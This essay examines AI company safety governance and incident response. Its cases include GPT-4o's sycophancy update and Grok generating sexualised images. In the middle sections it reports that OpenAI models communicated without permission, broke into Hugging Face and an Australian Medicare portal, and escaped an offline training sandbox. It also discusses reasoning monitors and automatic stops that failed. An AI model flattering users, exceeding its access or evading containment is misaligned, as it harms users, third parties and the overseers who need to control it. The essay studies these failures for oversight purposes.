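A major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model might cover only the first of three or four releases. An annual audit of how a company decides on releases would stay useful for longer, but few outsiders examine those decisions. Developers already pay outside specialists to test particular abilities or certify their security, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks a company's wider governance or whether it follows its own safety framework.

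Auditors need access to sensitive information, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Outside auditors may be more independent, but they increase this risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where a chief auditor inside the company works with outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board, but it lets the companies design the assurance themselves.

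### Who can say no

An internal auditor can tell the board that a release process is failing, but cannot stop a release. Somebody else needs that power, and it matters whether they must approve each release or can only object to it. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" to each shuttle launch, alongside NASA and its main contractor, so that no launch could go ahead without the safety body's agreement. Under a right to object, a safety officer who is unsure, badly informed or afraid to speak lets the launch go ahead by saying nothing. Columbia's safety staff were mostly silent, so requiring their agreement could have made a difference. However, a slow or overcautious approver can delay a safe release, including one that fixes a fault in the model people are already using.

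Someone must therefore be able to overrule the safety body, but it shouldn't be the manager whose deadline is at stake. When JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office broke a limit in 2012, the head of the office agreed to raise it. Griffin's arrangement at NASA was better in this respect, because disputes had to go to the administrator, who was responsible for both safety and the programme. An AI company could send disputes to its board and require a written reason for each decision to overrule. But a board may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying it could not trust him to be candid, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

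The board can settle only the disputes it hears about. During Columbia's flight, engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails about the foam, but none of them reached the managers running the mission. A safety team should be able to send its findings directly to whoever can overrule a release, without needing permission from the people it criticises. Naval Reactors also seeks out minority opinions. When nobody disagrees with a proposal, its leaders expect management to look for objections.

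All of these powers depend on money. A team that cannot run its own tests will have little to report and will struggle to justify blocking anything. The people it checks should not set its budget. At NASA, the shuttle programme set the budget for the safety staff who checked it. For an AI company, the budget has to include computing power. The company should probably promise the team a share of its current supply and publish how much the team received.

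Safety staff's pay is harder to get right. A bonus for growth gives them a reason to approve releases, but a bonus for avoiding accidents can be just as harmful. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. A company could instead pay safety staff for the quality of their investigations, including those that find no problems, and have the board set the pay of the person who leads them.

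## How have AI companies handled problems in running systems?

Even a well-funded, independent safety team can't do much if its company reacts too slowly after something goes wrong. The company can lose time in noticing the problem, deciding to act, stopping whatever is causing the harm, and telling the people affected.

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have dates precise enough to compare. Four involve OpenAI, partly because it has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures. The fifth involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

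| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to stop | Time to tell those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Two days after full release | Less than a day | About a day | Less than a week |
| Grok's image editing, from December 2025 | A few days | About a week | Five more days, and then only partly | No known notices |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | About seven weeks from the first signs | 22 days from an alert on 27 June | Began the same day | About a day |
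| Australian health portal, June 2026 | 54 days | Activity already over | Activity already over | 29 days |
| Training run of 20 September 2026 | 15 minutes | Part of the next figure | About two and a half hours | Public within six days |

The companies supplied most of these dates themselves, and each delay is measured from the end of the previous one only where the records allow it. The differences are still large enough to be informative, because each company was slow at a different stage.

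### The GPT-4o flattery update

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it combined several changes that staff had tested separately. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked like an improvement, but together they probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

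Before OpenAI released the update, the standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI relied on good figures over their vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

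That decision is hard to judge without knowing how often the testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers are uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. In 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so about 23% of the updates that worried them would be bad. That is too low to justify scrapping an update, but easily high enough to justify spending another week finding out what was bothering them, especially as users already had a working version.

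OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

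OpenAI was able to respond quickly because millions of people could see the fault and the company had an earlier version to restore, although that version also flattered people. The more serious delay came before the release, when the company had a warning but no rule for how to respond to it.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on people's judgement even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The promise gives testers' unease a formal place in the decision, which it had lacked. But OpenAI did not specify how much unease would be enough to stop a release, so a manager who wants to go ahead can still decide that a complaint is only about style.

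### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025 the social network X, which belonged to xAI, let its users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Within days people were using the feature to undress women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, where the people in the pictures could see them, so nobody needed special monitoring to discover the problem. The news site 404 Media had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would produce images of this kind on request.

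On 2 January 2026 a post from Grok's account admitted lapses in its safeguards, though the chatbot may have written it without staff involvement. Musk warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image editing in replies so that only paying subscribers could use it, and the British government complained that this merely made the feature a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop everyone from using Grok on the site to put real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later tested Grok and found that it still often produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that those people had not consented.

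The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, roughly 270,000 a day, Grok would have made about 1.9 million in the week between the post admitting lapses and the first restriction. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many people had consented, so the number of victims is uncertain. Even if only a small share of the images were abusive, a week's delay would still have allowed many abusive images to be made.

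Grok is hosted software, so X could have switched the feature off within hours, as Microsoft did with Tay. A source at xAI told CNN that Musk had resisted tighter safeguards. If that is right, better monitoring would have made little difference, because the person with the most power to act did not want those safeguards. OpenAI was willing to withdraw the update that made its model flatter users once it saw the effects, and that willingness probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than any technical factor.

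### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened during training and testing. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models also communicated with one another without permission and broke into other systems, including the company's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unusually frankly how the company missed the warning signs.

An internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On-call staff traced the alert to the models' unauthorised communication and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the unauthorised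 communication or understand its significance, so they let the evaluations restart with the same models.

The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations after a further alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own models were responsible. It told Hugging Face and made the news public on 21 July.

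The decision of 27 June looks terrible in hindsight, but it was understandable. The evaluation tested how well the models could hack, so suspicious activity was to be expected. The staff on call apparently did not know what another team had seen a month earlier. They may also have thought that stopping an expensive evaluation needed a stronger justification than letting it run. NASA's engineers had faced the same difficulty with Columbia.

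OpenAI also had a better monitor than the one that raised the alert. This software reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI already ran it on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It had not run the software on these evaluations, which was much the same mistake that CrowdStrike and Knight Capital had made. OpenAI thinks the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

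OpenAI's own records contained another clue. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI had been giving persistent models problems that might have no solution, with no safe way to give up. Someone who knew this in June might have paid more attention to the alert.

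OpenAI has described its failure in two slightly different ways. In its technical report, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary on its website, it wrote that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI concedes that people at the company had enough information to act.

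### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

After the breach, OpenAI searched records of billions of past training and test runs for similar incidents. By 12 August, Australian time, its security team had recorded one from 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages, released to parliament by the Australian government, to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines, and the model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The company noticed the breach after 54 days and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September.

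OpenAI reported the intrusion to an email address meant for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Staff saw the email the following afternoon. The government also lost time, because the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the intrusion until nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

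On 16 September, while Services Australia was still investigating, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that, for security reasons, OpenAI puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Publishing a weakness before the system's owner has repaired it could help other attackers, which is a good reason to delay telling the public. But the owner needs to know at once, since nobody else can repair it.

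Companies often wait to be sure of the facts, but the month's wait did not achieve this. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It had also identified activity at three other Australian public bodies, though some of the information involved was public.

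OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and the company's handling of it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI seems to have acted on this in the week before the hearing, when it alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported. Kwon also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

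OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records. Otherwise, it would never have noticed the breach and nobody would have criticised it. Comparing companies by how long they take to notice breaches therefore tends to punish those that investigate themselves. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records after the Hugging Face breach and found no sign of similar breaches of Australian government websites. But the problem is evidently not limited to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic had discovered that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and that Google's Gemini had also broken into several systems.

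### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts. Once the system pages the on-call staff, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also said it was clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

Under the new rule, staff must pause the evaluation when they are unsure, whereas in June it carried on. If the rule had been in force on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had traced the alert to real model behaviour.

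Stopping by default interrupts legitimate work. Suppose a company has 40 severe alerts in a month and only one is real. Staff clear 30 of the false alerts in time and pause the activity for the other nine and the real one. If each pause lasts four hours, the company loses 36 hours of work to false alarms. That is a small loss if it prevents something like the Hugging Face breach, but it may frustrate a research team whose run has stopped for the third time in a fortnight. The team might press the on-call staff to clear alerts faster, and hurried checks would weaken the rule even if nobody changed it.

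An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. A model in training, meant to work offline, got round the block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, down from 54 days, but the automatic stop did not work. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

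OpenAI said its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was right but insufficient because detecting an attempt does not end it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were inadequate. The company again paused work on its most capable models while it made further repairs.

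This incident seems to have done little harm, and it showed that the automatic stop was unreliable. A deliberate test would have been a less risky way to find this out. The company could stage a false emergency at an inconvenient hour, let the alert go off, and time how long the run takes to stop. Thirty minutes may also be too long for some systems, as it would have been at Knight Capital. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person, which makes it even more important that the automatic stop works.

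### The dispute over iterative deployment

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned and criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that this approach guarantees failures, which will get worse as models become more capable. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he called the company's culture "broken". In his view, the company hurries from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

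Defenders of iterative deployment reply that people found these dangers by using the systems. In its account of the flattery update, for example, OpenAI says that before 2025 it had not fully appreciated how many users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It probably could not have learned this in a laboratory.

OpenAI also argues that early release gives society time to adapt. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), Altman contrasted early release with spending five more years building something "jaw-dropping" in private.

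The incidents of 2026 complicate both positions. Altman was comparing gradual release with years of private development, and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems during private development. This weakens the case for secrecy as a safety measure. OpenAI also can't defend the incidents as a necessary part of letting the public adapt, because Australians had never heard of the model and so couldn't prepare for it. Robinson's complaint was about launches, but the breach happened during testing, so preventing it would have required OpenAI to slow its research as well as its launches.

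Much of the disagreement is about whether companies can learn to prevent accidents as fast as their models become more powerful. Suppose a company's first model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. With each new model, the company learns enough to halve the chance of an accident, but the damage an accident would cause triples because the model is more powerful. After four more models, the chance is only 0.6%, and the company can truthfully say that its safety record has never been better. But an accident would now cost $810 million, so the expected loss has risen to about $5 million. If the damage only doubled with each model, the expected loss would stay the same.

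Nobody knows the real figures. OpenAI's view that progress comes in modest steps assumes that the damage grows slowly enough for learning to keep up. Robinson expects the opposite, and says a loss of control over AI would be like a nuclear meltdown, but worse. If he is right, trial and error will fail at some point, even if it has worked well until then, because nobody will survive the accident to learn from it.

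Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a position between the two. He supports learning from use, and has pointed out that OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the model in stages and sharing what it learned at each one. But he distinguishes this from releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about. A company that does that learns only whether it will get away with it, instead of discovering something it could not have known before release.

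Brundage's distinction is useful because it can be applied to particular decisions. Grok's image editing falls on the wrong side of it, since journalists had described the problem seven months before X gave everyone the editing button. So does the decision to continue after the alert of 27 June, although that was a test and not a product. The flattery update is harder to place. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic and that some testers were uneasy, but nobody had connected the two. A company can stay on the right side by not looking hard for problems, so the distinction only works if the company has a duty to investigate its suspicions.

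### Nuclear plants, airports and high reliability

A body of research supports Robinson's comparison. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They called these organisations high reliability organisations. Their main examples were air traffic control, a Californian nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

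On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. During emergencies, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later developed these ideas for other kinds of organisation, retell the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day they honoured the seaman at a ceremony.

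An AI company could copy these habits without new science. If OpenAI had let its most experienced testers hold back the April 2025 update until they could explain their unease, it might have avoided the episode. An on-call engineer who expected praise for stopping an evaluation, even unnecessarily, might have made a different decision on 27 June.

The research also supports Robinson's main complaint. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini observed that these organisations can't rely on trial and error, because an error may leave no chance to try again. They try to anticipate failures instead, and they spend heavily on training and spare capacity.

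Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres can anticipate failures largely because they understand their technology very well. A reactor operator works with a design that engineers have analysed for years, and a controller knows how fast an airliner can climb. Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009) criticised research on such organisations for concentrating on those with stable technology and little uncertainty about how to run it safely. An AI company releases a new model every few months and does not fully understand the previous one. It can write a detailed procedure for a hazard it has seen before, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did something OpenAI had not planned for.

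When the navy adopted jets after the Second World War, its pilots had to learn to land faster, less familiar aircraft on ships designed for propeller planes. In 1954 alone, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people, according to Robert Rubel, a former naval aviator who studied the transition. The low accident rates that impressed the Berkeley researchers came decades later, after the navy had redesigned its decks, standardised its training and learned from thousands of crashes.

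The navy became reliable through trial and error, and a defender of iterative deployment could reasonably cite it as a precedent. But the navy lost its aircraft mostly one at a time, no single crash could have destroyed the fleet, and most of the dead were people who had joined it. AI developers may be able to follow the same path if failures stay small and separate, though someone will have to bear the losses. They can't follow it if one failure can spread through many systems at once.

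Some nuclear plant practices require less understanding of the technology. An American plant's licence lists equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. If the plant is in a condition the list does not provide for, the operators generally have one hour to begin shutting down. They do not have to show that the reactor is in danger. This is much like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, except that the plant would breach its licence if it kept running.

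Automatic shutdown systems have also failed at nuclear plants. On 25 February 1983, faulty circuit breakers prevented the system at the Salem plant in New Jersey from shutting down the reactor when needed. Operators took about half a minute to shut it down by hand. Investigators then discovered that the system had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment.

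## Do AI companies' self-imposed limits last?

An AI company can rewrite most of its own limits, unlike the operators of a nuclear plant, who cannot rewrite the licence that sets out when they must shut down. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of the company's most advanced models. No model was then close to the most dangerous capabilities, so promising to stop required almost no sacrifice. In 2026, each company concluded that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its framework.

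### The commitment problem

A company may be sincere when it sets a limit, but once the limit starts to restrict the company, somebody has to decide again whether to keep it. By then, keeping it means losing sales or falling behind a competitor. Economists call this a commitment problem. How well the limit holds depends on who can undo it, how fast they can do it, and what they would lose by doing so.

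Suppose a pause costs a company $50 million a week and will probably last ten weeks, for a total of $500 million. If dropping the limit would cost $200 million in lost customers and staff, the company will drop it. But suppose the company must give seven weeks' notice before weakening any limit. It has to pay for those seven weeks whatever it decides, so dropping the limit saves only the last three weeks, or $150 million. That is less than the $200 million it would lose, so it keeps the limit. The notice rule only works if the company can't easily drop that rule too.

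| Form of limit | Who can undo it | How fast | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team rule | The team or its manager | The same day | Little, if outsiders never knew about it |
| Executive policy | The chief executive | Days | Embarrassment, if the policy was public |
| Board or trust approval | Directors or trustees | Weeks | A recorded vote, and perhaps resignations |
| Contract | Both parties, or one that pays to leave | Months | Damages |
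| Law | The legislature | Usually years | A public political fight |

This order is approximate. A well-known public policy may be harder to drop than a contract with a partner who is happy to waive it. Even a law can be dropped before it takes effect, as Britain's reversed burden of proof for bankers was.

A limit that is hard to undo isn't always better, because a company that sets one before it understands the danger will probably get some of it wrong. Collingridge advised people in that position to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But a limit that is easy to correct is also easy to abandon, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is correcting its limit or abandoning it.

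### Anthropic's if-then promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

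Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act. The new condition was more likely to be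 met, because a competitive industry normally includes firms with weaker safeguards, while the emergency described in 2023 might never happen.

The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as unconditional. Holden Karnofsky accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining the company, and led the 2026 rewrite.

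Anthropic also keeps a public list of smaller changes (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that models no longer had to be protected against sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 that same month. Both changes had sensible reasons, and Karnofsky thinks stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. But in both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement that it had to meet itself.

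The policy nevertheless changed what Anthropic did. To meet ASL-3, it built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy. The work needed many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate. He is less sure it was worth all the effort. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 at a reasonable cost while still releasing models, so its success doesn't show what it would have done if it had needed to stop releasing them.

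### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. One reason it gave was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

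Another reason was that companies have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed a threshold when doing so triggers burdensome requirements. The higher levels of the old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. JPMorgan's traders had the same incentive when the bank adopted a model that halved their measured risk.

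On 10 February, two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its policy, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out, and still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the researcher threshold.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

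A weakness of the argument about competition is that every leading company can make it at once. If each refuses to stop because the others won't, nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer to. Anthropic also withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. The company concedes in the latest version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky answers that a last-minute change would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap a limit as soon as it became inconvenient.

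The argument about incentives seems stronger to an outsider, but it could also support a different remedy. If the people who would suffer from a pause are tempted to misread the tests, someone else could interpret them. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews. It has promised outside review in some cases and describes this as an experiment.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. In a follow-up post, he called the new policy a plan of action with no real commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

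Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would reward it for playing down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They preferred this last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

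They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reporting. They also suggested firmer promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. These would have been a fairly small burden, and outsiders could have checked them, so it is hard to see why competition ruled them out.

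### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Old policy | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | Required, unless Anthropic used the escape clause | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If those safeguards are not ready | Pause | Explain the risk and the decision in a public report |
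| Safety goals | Tied to thresholds | Published in a roadmap, not binding |
| Reports on overall risk | Occasional | Every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

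The new policy faced a serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and uses it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

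On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. METR, an independent evaluator, had already calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations had leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

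Karnofsky understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at a very similar threshold, to secure its models against state-backed attackers or stop. The new policy instead requires the company to pursue several published goals and report on its progress. These include doing ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for signs of trouble. Another goal was to match or exceed its paid outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

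A critic could fairly say that reaching the threshold once meant a pause and now leads to reports. But Anthropic also declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof, and a company seems very unlikely to do that if the declaration would stop its work. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. The forecasts are partly secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic made the declaration too early or too late.

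One conditional promise to delay has survived. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. OpenAI is advancing so quickly that Anthropic can probably argue that the condition about competitors is not met.

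### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium" risk. In 2025 OpenAI began allowing the release of "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. It also left open releasing a "critical" model if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which summarises a report in Fortune. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed and announce any adjustment to its requirements before making it, and would keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. This competitor clause resembles Anthropic's escape clause of 2024.

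OpenAI did not cite that clause when it faced its first "critical" model, Astra. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra unless the work met new security rules.

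| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
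| 20 September | Began a second pause after a model in training reached the internet |
| 1 October | Resumed training |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The new safeguards included ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimated would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported experts' estimates that OpenAI had spent another $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

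Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight.

### Did the framework cause the pauses?

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the pause only to the breach. Neither post gives the dates of the pause. If the pause began when OpenAI disclosed the breach, it would have ended by 4 August, two days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical.

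The framework better explains how OpenAI handled Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, although Astra had not been involved in the breach. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability.

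OpenAI's second pause followed the incident of 20 September, not a new threshold. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

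Incidents therefore seem to have caused both pauses, while the framework delayed one model. That is a disappointing result for a policy meant to identify dangers before they do harm. The framework rates what a model can do, but the Hugging Face breach happened partly because OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its models. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs a broader approach than the current framework.

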